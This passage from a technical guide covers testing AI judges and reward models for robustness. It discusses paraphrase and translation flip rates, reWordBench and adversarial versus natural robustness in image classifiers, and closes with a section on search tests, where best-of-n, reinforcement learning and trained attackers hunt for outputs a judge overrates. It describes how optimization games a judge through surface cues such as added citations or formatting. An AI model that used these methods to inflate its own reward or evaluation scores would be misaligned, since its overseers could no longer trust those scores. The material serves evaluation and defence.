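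Summary scores need a noise correction too. Elkins and Chun score each model by subtracting its lowest endorsement rate across four wordings from its highest. With a limited number of samples, that difference will be above zero even if wording has no effect. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.1 both scored 0.18 before correction. Subtracting the difference expected by chance lowered Gemini-3-Flash's score to 0.07 but GPT-5.1's only to 0.16.

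### Adding a control with reversed content

A judge that approves every plan has a flip rate of zero, and so does one that looks only at the plan's title. The tester therefore also needs some edits that should change the verdict.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, a study of medical advice. They wrote 50 cases, each with two defensible recommendations. In one, the parents of a very premature baby with severe bleeding in the brain want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, while several clinicians think the procedures have become disproportionate. The model has to recommend intensive care or comfort care.

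The researchers separated the neutral facts of each case from the phrases that carried a value, such as a patient's stated wish. They paraphrased these phrases at five strengths, from about 20% of the words changed to all of them. They also wrote versions that reversed the phrase, so that a patient who had wanted treatment A now wanted treatment B. Three models each answered every version ten times.

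| Version of the case | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|
| Identical copy | 3% |
| Paraphrase, at each of the five strengths | Below 9% |
| Reversed value | 23% |

Testing paraphrases of several strengths is more informative than testing a single rewording. If the models were responding to particular words, they should flip more often as more words change. They did, but paraphrase strength explained less than 0.3% of the variation in flip rates. The researchers also found no significant difference between paraphrases and identical copies, but this doesn't show that the two are the same, because a true gap of a few points could produce these results.

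The models changed their recommendation in 23% of runs, so they do respond to the content. It is harder to say whether they respond enough. In the other 77%, the recommendation stayed the same after a value was reversed, which may be reasonable because the researchers left the rest of the case unchanged and the other considerations could still decide it. To find out, someone would have to ask physicians about the reversed cases as well. The town can have its panel judge the reversed flood plans along with the originals, then measure how often the judge changes its verdict on the plans where the panel changed its own.

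### Reporting flips, accuracy and direction

A judge's verdicts can flip often without its accuracy dropping. Suppose that translating 400 plans turns 40 correct verdicts into wrong ones and 40 wrong verdicts into correct ones. Accuracy is unchanged, but the flip rate is 20%, and planners whose proposals are now misjudged gain nothing from the corrections to others. A report should give both the accuracy drop and the flip rate, with the repeat rate beside the flip rate.

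Averages over different kinds of case can also hide flips in opposite directions. In Elkins and Chun's data, moving from "should" to "should not" raised the US commercial models' measured endorsement only from 25% to 34% over all 14 dilemmas. In the robbery dilemma, it rose from 40% to 98%. In the medical dilemmas, endorsement by commercial models fell from 41% to 7%.

"Measured endorsement" can be wrong here, because the models could only agree or disagree, and the scoring counts disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the act. Human coders checked 102 responses that this method had scored as endorsements and found that 39 weren't, including 25 that opposed the act. A tester should therefore let the judge answer "can't tell", and should read a sample of the explanations.

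Using another language model for that reading may not work. When Elkins and Chun used GPT-4o-mini to code the answers, it matched the human labels 81% of the time but never used the categories for refusing or abstaining, so it forced the hedged answers into a yes or no, as the original format had.

Some flips also matter more than others. On the Reddit posts, a verdict could move from "the other person is at fault" to "no one is at fault", which leaves the narrator blameless in both cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that 58% of flips under rewriting did change whether the narrator was to blame. For the plan judge, a flip that turns a rejected plan into the town's first choice is worth reporting separately.

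Finally, the number of separate plans limits what the test can show, however many times the judge reads each one. Elkins and Chun collected about 27,000 responses from only 14 dilemmas, and the 95% interval around GPT-5.1's sensitivity score runs from 0.03 to 0.36. If the judge's verdict flips 3% of the time on identical copies of flood plans and 7.5% of the time on paraphrases, the town needs about 380 separate plans, rather than 20 plans run 19 times each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (treating the two sets of flips as independent).

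### Testing across languages

To test a judge on new languages, the tester can translate existing items or use native items, written originally in each language. Translation keeps the plan the same, so the tester can count how often the judge's verdict flips, but speakers of the new language might disagree with the original labels. Native items come with local labels, but they may be harder in one language than in another.

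In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open-weight models in six languages, using both moral questions translated from English and questions written and labeled by Chinese speakers. On the translated questions, the models did best in English, as one would expect when English speakers supplied the labels. On the Chinese speakers' questions, they did best in Russian, with a score of 0.51, and slightly better in English than in Chinese, although by the same reasoning they should have done best in Chinese.

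They then used 194 items per language with judgments from speakers of that language. The scores are weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for some verdicts being more common than others.

| Language | Score against local judgments |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

A judge validated in English could thus be far less reliable in Hindi, and an English answer key can't be the whole reason. The full cause is unclear. Farid and colleagues describe both the scenarios and the judgments as native to each community, so the items may differ in difficulty. Formatting may also cause some of the gap, since in one of their examples the model produced no readable verdict in Hindi. A tester should count unreadable answers separately from wrong ones because they need different remedies.

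In the same example, the model's verdict flips across languages. Someone has stopped exercising with their trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. The model accepted this as a fair reason in English, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, but in Arabic it called the decision unreasonable on the grounds that the trainer could no longer train effectively.

On the translated English questions, verdicts differed between English and Spanish for 18% of items and between English and Chinese for 21%. Finding out how much of this comes from the language would require subtracting the disagreement between two English runs.

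Bad translation could also produce such differences. Farid and colleagues checked for this with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. In plots of ten scenarios at a time, translations of the same scenario sat close together. This is good evidence that the topic survived, but a lost "not" or a harsher word could easily go unnoticed in such a plot. For the plan judge, a bilingual reader should check the main claims of each translated plan. Portuguese speakers on the panel should also give new verdicts on some of the translations, because the English verdicts may not carry over.

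### Reward models under changes that preserve the ranking

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, so the difficulty is deciding which changes to the text should leave the score unchanged. For example, putting a response in quotation marks doesn't change its meaning, but a slightly lower score for worse style would be fair.

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, avoid this problem by comparing pairs of responses. They took prompts from RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and applied the same kind of change to both responses. The scores may change, but the better response should still score higher. They used 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra spaces around punctuation, and translation into Spanish and back, and tested ten of the top reward models on RewardBench.

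All ten models lost accuracy, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. Large models did no better than small ones, and models that compare responses in words did no better than those that output a number. The models' ranking also changed. Of the seven that output a number, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. A town choosing a judge by its RewardBench score might therefore pick the wrong one.

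The mathematics questions show that a judge can score well for the wrong reason. In every pair, the correct response had its final answer in a box, and the incorrect one had it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%, so some of the original accuracy evidently came from the box. This is a real example of the problem with the imaginary plan judge, which checks only whether a plan cites a hydrology report.

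Paraphrases did less damage than most other changes. Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model of their own in the standard way, and its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 93.6% to 78.3% over all the changes that applied. Paraphrasing alone cost it 5.0 points. A tester who tried only paraphrases would have missed most of the problem. (Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores made the drops smaller.)

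A few of the changes were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of the correct program and "# good" after every line of the incorrect one. They still count as natural shift by the criterion used here, because the researchers designed them without looking at any model's scores. Wu and colleagues expect changes tailored to a particular model to do more harm.

Their pairwise test also misses some instability, because some changes moved the scores a great deal without changing the ranking. This doesn't matter if the town only wants to know which of two plans is better, but reinforcement learning uses the scores themselves.

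### New domains and newer planners

A flip rate makes no sense when the domain changes, because items in one domain have no matching items in the other. A plan for a school timetable, for example, has no matching flood plan. The tester instead needs to collect new panel verdicts and measure the judge's accuracy against them. The natural comparison for that accuracy is how often panel members agree with one another on the same items, as in Stiennon and colleagues' test on news summaries.

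The tester can also check whether the judge's confidence is right, which accuracy alone doesn't measure. One way is to collect pairs of school plans whose scores differ by about 2 points and see whether the panel chooses the higher-scoring plan 88% of the time, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If the panel chooses it only 70% of the time, the judge is overconfident in the new domain, even if its accuracy hasn't changed. Someone who trusts the judge when the score gap is large and sends close cases to the panel would then send too few.

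New models raise a similar problem. Suppose the town replaces its planner. The new drafts are a natural shift for the judge only if nobody trained or selected the new planner using the judge's scores, so the tester should check this first. The tester then draws new drafts, has the panel compare them in pairs and measures the judge's accuracy. Accuracy may fall because a better planner writes drafts of more even quality, which are harder for anyone to rank. If panel members also agree with one another less on the new drafts, part of the fall comes from harder comparisons and not from a flaw in the judge.

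The judge itself may also change. Chandak and colleagues ran their 50 cases on GPT-5.2 and later on GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model was more consistent, giving at least nine identical answers out of ten in 92% of cases, compared with 80% for the older model. But its usual recommendation differed from the older model's in 6 of the 50 cases. A test result applies only to the version tested, so an updated judge needs a new test.

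### What a pass supports

A judge that passes these tests is reliable on average over the kinds of variation they cover. If only 5% of paraphrases flip its verdict, a plan whose author happened to use different words will probably get the same verdict.

A low average flip rate gives much less protection against an author who tries many wordings. If each of 20 paraphrases had an independent 5% chance of flipping the verdict, at least one would do so 64% of the time. In practice flips cluster on borderline plans, so fewer plans would be at risk, but their risk would be higher than the average. The result also doesn't extend to changes the tester left out, as the contrast between paraphrases and reWordBench's other changes shows.

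A judge's flip rate gives a lower bound on its error rate. When two versions of a plan deserve the same verdict but get different ones, at least one verdict is wrong, so a flip rate of 24% means an error rate of at least 12%, averaged over the two versions. A judge that never flips may still be wrong every time, so the flip rate gives no upper bound on errors.

Judges that are stable across runs still contradict one another. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96% of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's posts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so on about 94%. Yet no two of the four models tested agreed on more than 77.3% of posts. If each post has one right verdict, then on more than a fifth of posts at least one of these two judges is wrong.

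Some cases may have no single right verdict, and a judge's stable answers can then hide a real disagreement. Chandak and colleagues put their 50 medical cases to 25 US physicians, and in 24 of them neither recommendation won more than 70% of the votes. The models mostly gave the same answer every time, and they were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. GPT-5.2, one of the three models that held up well under paraphrase, made choices that implied a weight of about 6% on patient autonomy, compared with about 44% for the physicians as a group. Its overall priorities were further from the group's than those of 95% of the individual physicians. The physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, so their views may not represent the profession's, let alone patients'. But rewording the cases would not have revealed the gap between the model and the physicians,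 because it only appears when someone compares the model's verdicts with people's.

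## What image classifiers show about the link between the two kinds of robustness

Researchers have tested the same models under both kinds of shift for longest in image classification. They have attacked classifiers with small, deliberately chosen pixel changes since about 2014, and they have also collected new photographs to see how well the classifiers transfer. A program can count the errors an attack causes without human judgment, because a photograph of a goldfinch still shows a goldfinch if no pixel changes by more than 4 steps on a scale of 255. Most researchers also use the same few datasets, above all ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes, so they can compare hundreds of classifiers directly.

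Much of this evidence dates from 2019 to 2024, and many of the classifiers are now old. Their age matters less for whether the two kinds of robustness occur together than for how accurate classifiers can be, although newer models could still behave differently.

### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

A classifier that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on unusual ones too. To separate robustness from accuracy, Taori and colleagues defined the effective robustness of a classifier f as

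$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is accuracy under the shift, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with standard accuracy x. They estimated β by fitting a straight line to models trained without any robustness method, after converting accuracies to log-odds, log(x/(1−x)).

Suppose one classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the shifted images. But if ordinary models with 80% accuracy usually fall to 66%, and those with 90% usually fall to 81%, the first classifier has an effective robustness of +9 points and the second has −5.

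Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. For ordinary models, standard ImageNet accuracy closely predicted accuracy on new photographs. On ImageNetV2, whose creators repeated ImageNet's original collection procedure, r² rounded to 1.00. It was 0.95 on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied positions and rooms, and 0.95 and 0.83 on frames from two video collections.

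They then compared effective robustness on ImageNetV2 with two synthetic measures, using the models with robustness methods or extra training data. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions such as noise, blur and simulated fog, and −0.05 for attacks. The near-zero correlation with attacks means that, within this group, a model's effective robustness on new photographs was almost useless for predicting how it would perform under attack, and vice versa.

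The near-zero figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because effective robustness on ImageNetV2 hardly varies. The largest gain among the more accurate models was 2.1 points, which leaves little variation for any other measure to predict. However, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on the other natural shifts, and effective robustness varies much more on some of those.

There were two exceptions, both involving adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right labels for the attacked images. Models trained this way did better than expected on the worst-frame video test, with effective robustness averaging 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on the other. But they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that they did worse in absolute terms. On the first collection, they were on average 8.5 points less accurate on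 the worst frames than models with the same architecture trained without attacks.

The other exception, on ImageNet-R, is harder to dismiss. This dataset contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. They look nothing like photographs with slightly altered pixels. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points on ImageNet-R and scored 5.7 points higher than its ordinary counterpart. So training against attacks can improve performance on a large natural shift, although the evidence is one model on one dataset.

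ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Classifiers less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, but above that level each extra point of ImageNet accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Similarly, a judge that does well on a test set built from an older judge's mistakes may have gained only general accuracy.

### CLIP does better on new images and worse under attack

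CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions from the web, is the clearest case of a model having one kind of robustness without the other. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with descriptions such as "a photo of a large goldfinch" and picks the class whose descriptions fit best, so it can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP with standard ImageNet classifiers on 7 natural shifts, 3 synthetic shifts and 11 attacks. The table shows the versions built on ResNet50. CLIP has much lower ImageNet accuracy, so the last two columns divide each result by the model's own ImageNet accuracy.

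| Test | Standard model | CLIP | Share kept, standard | Share kept, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% | | |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 62.7% | 52.6% | 82% | 88% |
| ObjectNet (objects at home) | 35.8% | 39.8% | 47% | 67% |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 35.1% | 60.5% | 46% | 101% |
| Attack made on another network | 56.2% | 54.3% | 74% | 91% |
| NES, using the model's outputs | 57.9% | 30.5% | 76% | 51% |
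| Repeated attack using the model's parameters | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Name of a wrong class printed on the image | 68.7% | 22.6% | 90% | 38% |

The shares are approximate because the attacks in the table used only 1,000 images and some test sets cover fewer classes than ImageNet. CLIP can keep 101% on ImageNet-R because that test set has only 200 classes.

NES is the attack most like a planner searching against a judge. Without access to the model's parameters, it makes small random changes to an image, measures how the model's outputs change, and steps in the direction that makes an error more likely. CLIP keeps about half its accuracy under NES, while the standard model keeps about three quarters. CLIP also keeps less in all four architectures that have both versions, at 51–65% compared with 75–92% for the standard models.

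Two other rows show why the details of an attack matter. In one, the attacker altered images to fool a ResNet-152 and then gave them to both models, and CLIP kept the larger share of its accuracy. The search had used another network's outputs, so for CLIP this was close to a natural shift, and CLIP probably shares fewer of ResNet-152's faults than the standard ResNet50 does. In the other, the attacker used each model's own parameters for many steps, and both models dropped to about zero, so the test no longer separated them. A comparison of two judges under search could similarly favor one judge when the attack was built against a third model, the other under a moderate search, and neither under a strong one.

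The last row counts as a natural shift here because the testers used no model's outputs to create it. They printed the name of a randomly chosen wrong class at random places on each picture. CLIP failed badly because it learned from text as well as images and responds to written words. Its advantage on natural shifts therefore depends on which shifts the tester includes.

CLIP's advantage on the others is also uncertain because its training data may have included near-copies of the test images. The full training set is not public, so Wang and colleagues used a public collection of images that formed part of it. When they removed test images that closely resembled images in this collection, CLIP's accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 but rose on a set of artificially stylized images. They conclude that overlap could explain at least part of CLIP's natural robustness. This evidence is limited because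 images that resemble many others on the web may also be easier to recognize, in which case removing them would lower accuracy even if CLIP had gained nothing from the overlap. They also did not focus this check on ImageNet-R, where the gap is largest.

CLIP's lower accuracy can't fully explain its fragility, since many adversarially trained models are about as inaccurate and resist attacks much better. It could still explain part of it, because dividing by ordinary accuracy corrects for images CLIP got wrong from the start, but not for images it got right by a narrow margin.

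CLIP is thus a counterexample to the idea that natural robustness implies robustness under search, but it doesn't show that the two usually conflict. The best evidence for that claim comes from training classifiers to resist attacks.

### How training against attacks can raise reliance on backgrounds

Suppose most photographs of waterbirds show water. A classifier can recognize the bird by its shape, which is a core feature, or by the water, which is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't make the bird a waterbird. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed that adversarial training can increase a model's reliance on spurious features like the water.

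Their mathematical model is a linear regression. The true value is $Y = \langle X, \theta^{\text{opt}}\rangle + W$, where X is a list of normally distributed features, W is noise, and $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ gives weight only to the core features. An attacker may add any change δ to the features whose size in the $\ell_p$ norm is at most ε. The learner chooses weights θ to minimize the average squared error under the worst such change.

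The attacker can move the prediction by at most $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and will always move it away from the truth. An error of size $|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|$ therefore grows by exactly that amount. Squaring and averaging gives the theorem:

$$L_{p,\epsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi},\quad c_2 = 1-c_1^2.$$

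Here $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error without an attack. Minimizing it alone would give the true weights. The term $\epsilon\|\theta\|_q$ favors weights that limit the attacker's effect, even if they somewhat reduce accuracy without an attack.

A small example shows when spurious features reduce that leverage. Suppose the label equals the core feature, and the spurious feature copies it exactly in the training data. The learner can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or a weight of ½ on each feature. Both choices are perfectly accurate without an attack.

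| Limit on the attacker | Largest shift, core feature only | Largest shift, weight split equally |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁: the changes to all features sum to at most ε | ε | 0.50ε |
| ℓ₂: the change has length at most ε | ε | 0.71ε |
| ℓ∞: each feature changes by at most ε | ε | ε |

Under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ limits, an attacker must divide the perturbation budget between two features to corrupt both, so splitting the weight between them helps the learner. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change both features fully, so splitting the weight doesn't help. Relying on the spurious feature can still help under ℓ∞ if that feature has a larger scale. For example, if it is always three times the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on it alone predicts the label perfectly and limits the attacker to shifting the prediction by ε/3.

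If the correlation breaks, so that the second feature is unrelated to the label but keeps the same spread, the learner that split its weight has a mean squared error equal to half the variance of the label, while the learner that used only the core feature still makes no errors. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with imperfect correlations. Reliance on spurious features rose with the attacker's budget under ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, but under ℓ∞ it rose only when the spurious features had a larger scale. The model assumes that core and spurious features are separate inputs, but they may be mixed in a photograph, as when an object's color is the misleading cue.

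They then tested the prediction on 20 adversarially trained classifiers, which covered two ResNet sizes, each trained against ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ attacks at five budgets. One of the five benchmarks was ImageNet-9, which keeps the object in each picture but replaces the background. The new background comes from another picture of either the same class or a random class, and the difference in accuracy between these two versions measures reliance on backgrounds. Nine of the ten ℓ₂-trained models had a larger difference than ordinarily trained ones, compared with five of the ten ℓ∞-trained models. For the ResNet50 trained with the largest ℓ₂ budget, random backgrounds removed 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet50.

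On Waterbirds, which places land birds and waterbirds on matching or mismatched backgrounds, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of background grew for all ten ℓ₂ models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models. Two other benchmarks measured how much accuracy fell when noise was added to the object or to its surroundings. As the training budget rose, ℓ₂-trained models depended relatively less on the object on both benchmarks, while ℓ∞-trained models did so on only one.

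The evidence from the fifth benchmark, ObjectNet, is less convincing. Adversarially trained models kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy on it than ordinary models, and Moayeri and colleagues take this to show reduced robustness even after allowing for lower accuracy. But a constant fraction is the wrong baseline if accuracies follow a straight line in log-odds, as Taori and colleagues found. The standard ResNet50 in the CLIP comparison keeps 47% of its ImageNet accuracy on ObjectNet. With the same drop in log-odds, an ordinary model with 56% ImageNet accuracy, which is what the ResNet50 trained with the largest ℓ₂ budget has, would keep only about 33%. Some of the apparent loss of robustness may therefore be due to lower ImageNet accuracy. The background tests don't depend on this baseline in the same way, and on those tests the less accurate models often had larger gaps even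 in absolute terms.

Moayeri and colleagues added a faint color cue to a set of small images, making most images in five classes redder and most in the other five greener. Classifiers trained with a stronger cue were more accurate under attack, as long as the cue still held in the test images. Their accuracy improved up to four times as much on attacked images as on unattacked ones. A classifier can thus pass a search test partly because it uses a cue that will mislead it when the pattern changes.

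More recent work suggests that the trade-off depends on the data. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) found that training on data perturbed by ℓ∞ attacks can improve robustness to a changed distribution when the spurious correlation is moderate, or even when it is strong if the core feature is easy to learn. They relied on a theory of linear classifiers and simulations on artificial data, so their results show that exceptions to the trade-off are possible but not how common they are in photographs.

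The trade-off concerns how search-resistant training affects natural robustness. It is not evidence that a classifier chosen for its natural robustness will be worse under attack.

### The case that random and adversarial errors are linked

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* makes the main opposing argument, that random and adversarial errors belong to the same set of mistakes. Random noise is a natural shift by the criterion of influence. If a classifier misreads some noisy copies of an image, its errors take up part of the space around that image, and an attacker only has to find the nearest one.

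How near that is follows from a theorem about Gaussian noise. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ in each pixel value, and the classifier misreads a fraction μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half. Then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance of

$$-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

from an error, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This holds for any classifier, however complicated. For a fixed error rate, errors are as far away as they can be when the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat.

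At an error rate of 1%, this distance is 2.3σ, the same as for a linear classifier. In the small images of CIFAR-10, another standard dataset, a typical noisy copy is about 24 times that far from the original. The researchers attacked several neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found errors at roughly the distances expected from the networks' error rates in noise if the boundary were flat.

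This supports inferring that a classifier that fails on random inputs will also fail under a small directed search. Passing on random inputs offers little reassurance. For the median noisy copy to be at least 1.0 away from an error at σ = 0.1, the error rate in noise would have to be below about $10^{-23}$, which no sample could confirm.

The same study found that improving one kind of robustness also improved the other. Adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 classifier better on noisy and blurred images, and training on noise gave moderate protection against attacks. Several published defenses appeared to stop attacks until other researchers broke them. Those defenses also failed to improve accuracy on noisy images, so a noise test would easily have exposed them. Kindermans and Staats likewise found that training on Gaussian noise removed most adversarial errors in their artificial visual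 problem.

The improvements didn't extend to every corruption. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier was 55% accurate and the ordinary one 86%. The adversarially trained classifier also did worse in fog. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved resistance to small attacks without improving accuracy on noisy images.

These findings are compatible with the near-zero correlation that Taori and colleagues reported, because the two studies measured different natural shifts. Adding Gaussian noise to an image produces one that is close to it in pixel space, in the same region the attacker searches. A photograph of a different goldfinch is far from the original in that space. Adversarial training helped most with noise, blur and neighboring video frames, which all change a picture slightly, and did worst where contrast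 or the background changed. ImageNet-R doesn't fit this pattern, so similarity to the attack is only a rough guide to where robustness will carry over.

### Attacks outside the trained budget

Classifiers now resist small pixel changes much better than they did in 2019, but defended models are less accurate on unmodified images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 defended models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each model with a standard set of four attacks. The strongest ImageNet model is 78.8% accurate on unmodified images and 62.1% accurate when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 4 parts in 255. The best undefended model is 91.0% accurate on unmodified images. On average, defended ImageNet models are 8.5 points less accurate on these images than undefended models of the same architecture. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so unlisted models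 may do better.

A high score on this leaderboard shows robustness only to the type of change the attack budget allows. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that the MultiRobustBench benchmark tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Their worst-case accuracy across all the attacks was below that of random guessing.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ran a search with no limit on pixel changes. They adjusted an image generator's inputs until two defended classifiers confidently gave the resulting image different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". The search produced 22 images per round for up to 500 rounds and used only the classifiers' outputs to choose what to try next. This resembles a planner's search against a judge more closely than a pixel attack does, because it searches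 everything the generator can produce and doesn't have to stay close to a starting image.

Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85–87% of the time. Each of the four classifiers predicted it 49–51% of the time on the pictures made using that classifier. One of the four scores 62.3% on the leaderboard's attacks.

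The second figure sounds worse than it is because the two classifiers always disagree. Whichever label a person chooses, exactly one of them is right, so the average over all four has to be about 50%. The search does show that there are many pictures on which people mostly agree about what they see while a classifier with strong protection against pixel attacks is confidently wrong. Seventeen other defended classifiers, which played no part in making the pictures, provide a fairer measure. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Defended classifiers therefore share some of these errors, and a search against one can expose faults in another.

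### Where the analogy with text judges is weak

Limiting attacks to tiny pixel changes gives image researchers one advantage over people who test value judges. An image keeps its correct label after a tiny change, so any change in the classifier's answer is an error. But deleting the word "not" from a flood plan can reverse what it proposes, and a planner that rewrites the costs may have made the plan better. The panel therefore has to judge each high-scoring plan that a search finds before anyone can call its score a mistake.

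The second is a boundary on the search. "Within 4 parts in 255" defines a set of images, and accuracy on the worst image in that set is a meaningful quantity, even if it is hard to compute. A limit on n or on KL divergence restricts how much a planner's output distribution changes, but it doesn't keep any single plan close to an original. A judge has a robust accuracy in the image researchers' sense only if the tester also specifies which edits are allowed, such as synonym swaps only. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a related criticism of image tests, that limits on small pixel changes leave out natural variation such as lighting and weather.

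Most of the attacks above also differ from a planner in that they succeed if they cause any wrong label, while a planner benefits only from errors that raise its score. A classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore closer to the judge's overall error rate, which includes scores that are too high and too low, than to the harm done by best-of-n.

These differences could reverse the trade-off with spurious features. In the linear model, relying on the background helps because the attacker can make only a limited total change, and changing the background uses up some of it. A planner has no such limit and can easily add a citation to a hydrology report to every plan, but it can't make a bad sea wall hold back more water by rewriting the description. If the attacker in the linear model could change the spurious feature by any amount but couldn't change the core features, any weight on the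 spurious feature would make the worst-case error unlimited, and the best learner would ignore it. Training a judge on the texts that a search finds might therefore make it less dependent on surface features, provided the panel labels those texts correctly.

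## How to test a judge by search

In a search test, the tester uses the judge's scores to look for outputs that the judge overrates. A planner writes plans that score well with the plan judge, and the panel reads the highest-scoring plans without knowing their scores. Weak searches take little effort and resemble the way most people use a judge, so it makes sense to run them first and move on to stronger ones as long as the judge keeps passing.

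| Search | What to record | Sign of failure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with growing n | The judge's score and the panel's verdict for the winner at each n, and the KL | The panel's approval stalls or falls while the score keeps rising | Approval has clearly fallen, or n is well above anything the town will use |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Both scores at regular checkpoints, the KL from the original planner, the size of the penalty | The same, or nearly identical text for every brief | Approval has fallen at several checkpoints in a row, or training has run well past its planned length |
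| Reinforcement learning without a penalty | Both scores and the KL | The same | Approval is below the original planner's, or the budget has run out |
| An attacker trained to find overrated outputs | How many outputs the judge puts above a good reference plan and the panel puts below it; the KL, if it is finite; the amount of training | Any case the panel confirms | The confirmed cases show a pattern, or the attacker finds planted flaws in a copy of the judge but nothing in the judge itself |

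A judge that fails against a trained attacker may still be good enough for best-of-16 sampling, so the tester should report how strong the search was when the judge failed.

### Running best-of-n

One large pool of drafts is enough to test every n. Suppose the planner writes N = 10,000 drafts for each brief (one stretch of river, say), and the judge scores them all. In a random set of n drafts from this pool, the draft with the i-th lowest score wins with probability

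$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n},$$

because the other n − 1 drafts must all come from the i − 1 below it. Weighting the panel's verdicts by these probabilities gives the expected quality of best-of-n, with much less noise than drawing a single set of n and looking at its winner. Gao and colleagues averaged over subsets in this way.

The panel needs to read only part of the pool. The winner of 100 random drafts is among the pool's top 300 about 95% of the time, and the winner of 1,000 is among the top 30 about as often. At n = 10,000, only one draft per brief counts, so precision depends on the number of briefs.

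### The overoptimization curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true quality changes as search gets stronger. Their gold standard was a reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold standard. Two formulas fit the results well:

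$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{KL}}.$$

R is the gain in gold-standard score over the original policy, in standard deviations. The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and between judges. A large α means early search improves the outputs quickly, and a large β means further search soon stops helping.

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This gives d = α/(2β) and a gain of α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 drafts.

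| n | KL (nats) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.65 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Best-of-16 achieves 90% of the largest possible gain, and going on to best-of-1,000 loses almost nothing. The gain would disappear only at 16 nats, or about 24 million drafts.

A small panel study can easily miss the decline because the curve is so flat. Quality falls by 0.15 standard deviations between n = 147 and n = 10,000. If the difference between the two winners has a standard deviation of 1 across briefs, the town needs about 350 briefs for an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

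For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and the gain there is βd. With the illustrative values α = 0.36 and β = 0.12, the peak is at about 55 nats with a gain of 0.89. At 4 nats, where best-of-n peaks in the example, reinforcement learning has gained only 0.55. In the experiments, too, reinforcement learning used more KL but peaked at a higher true quality.

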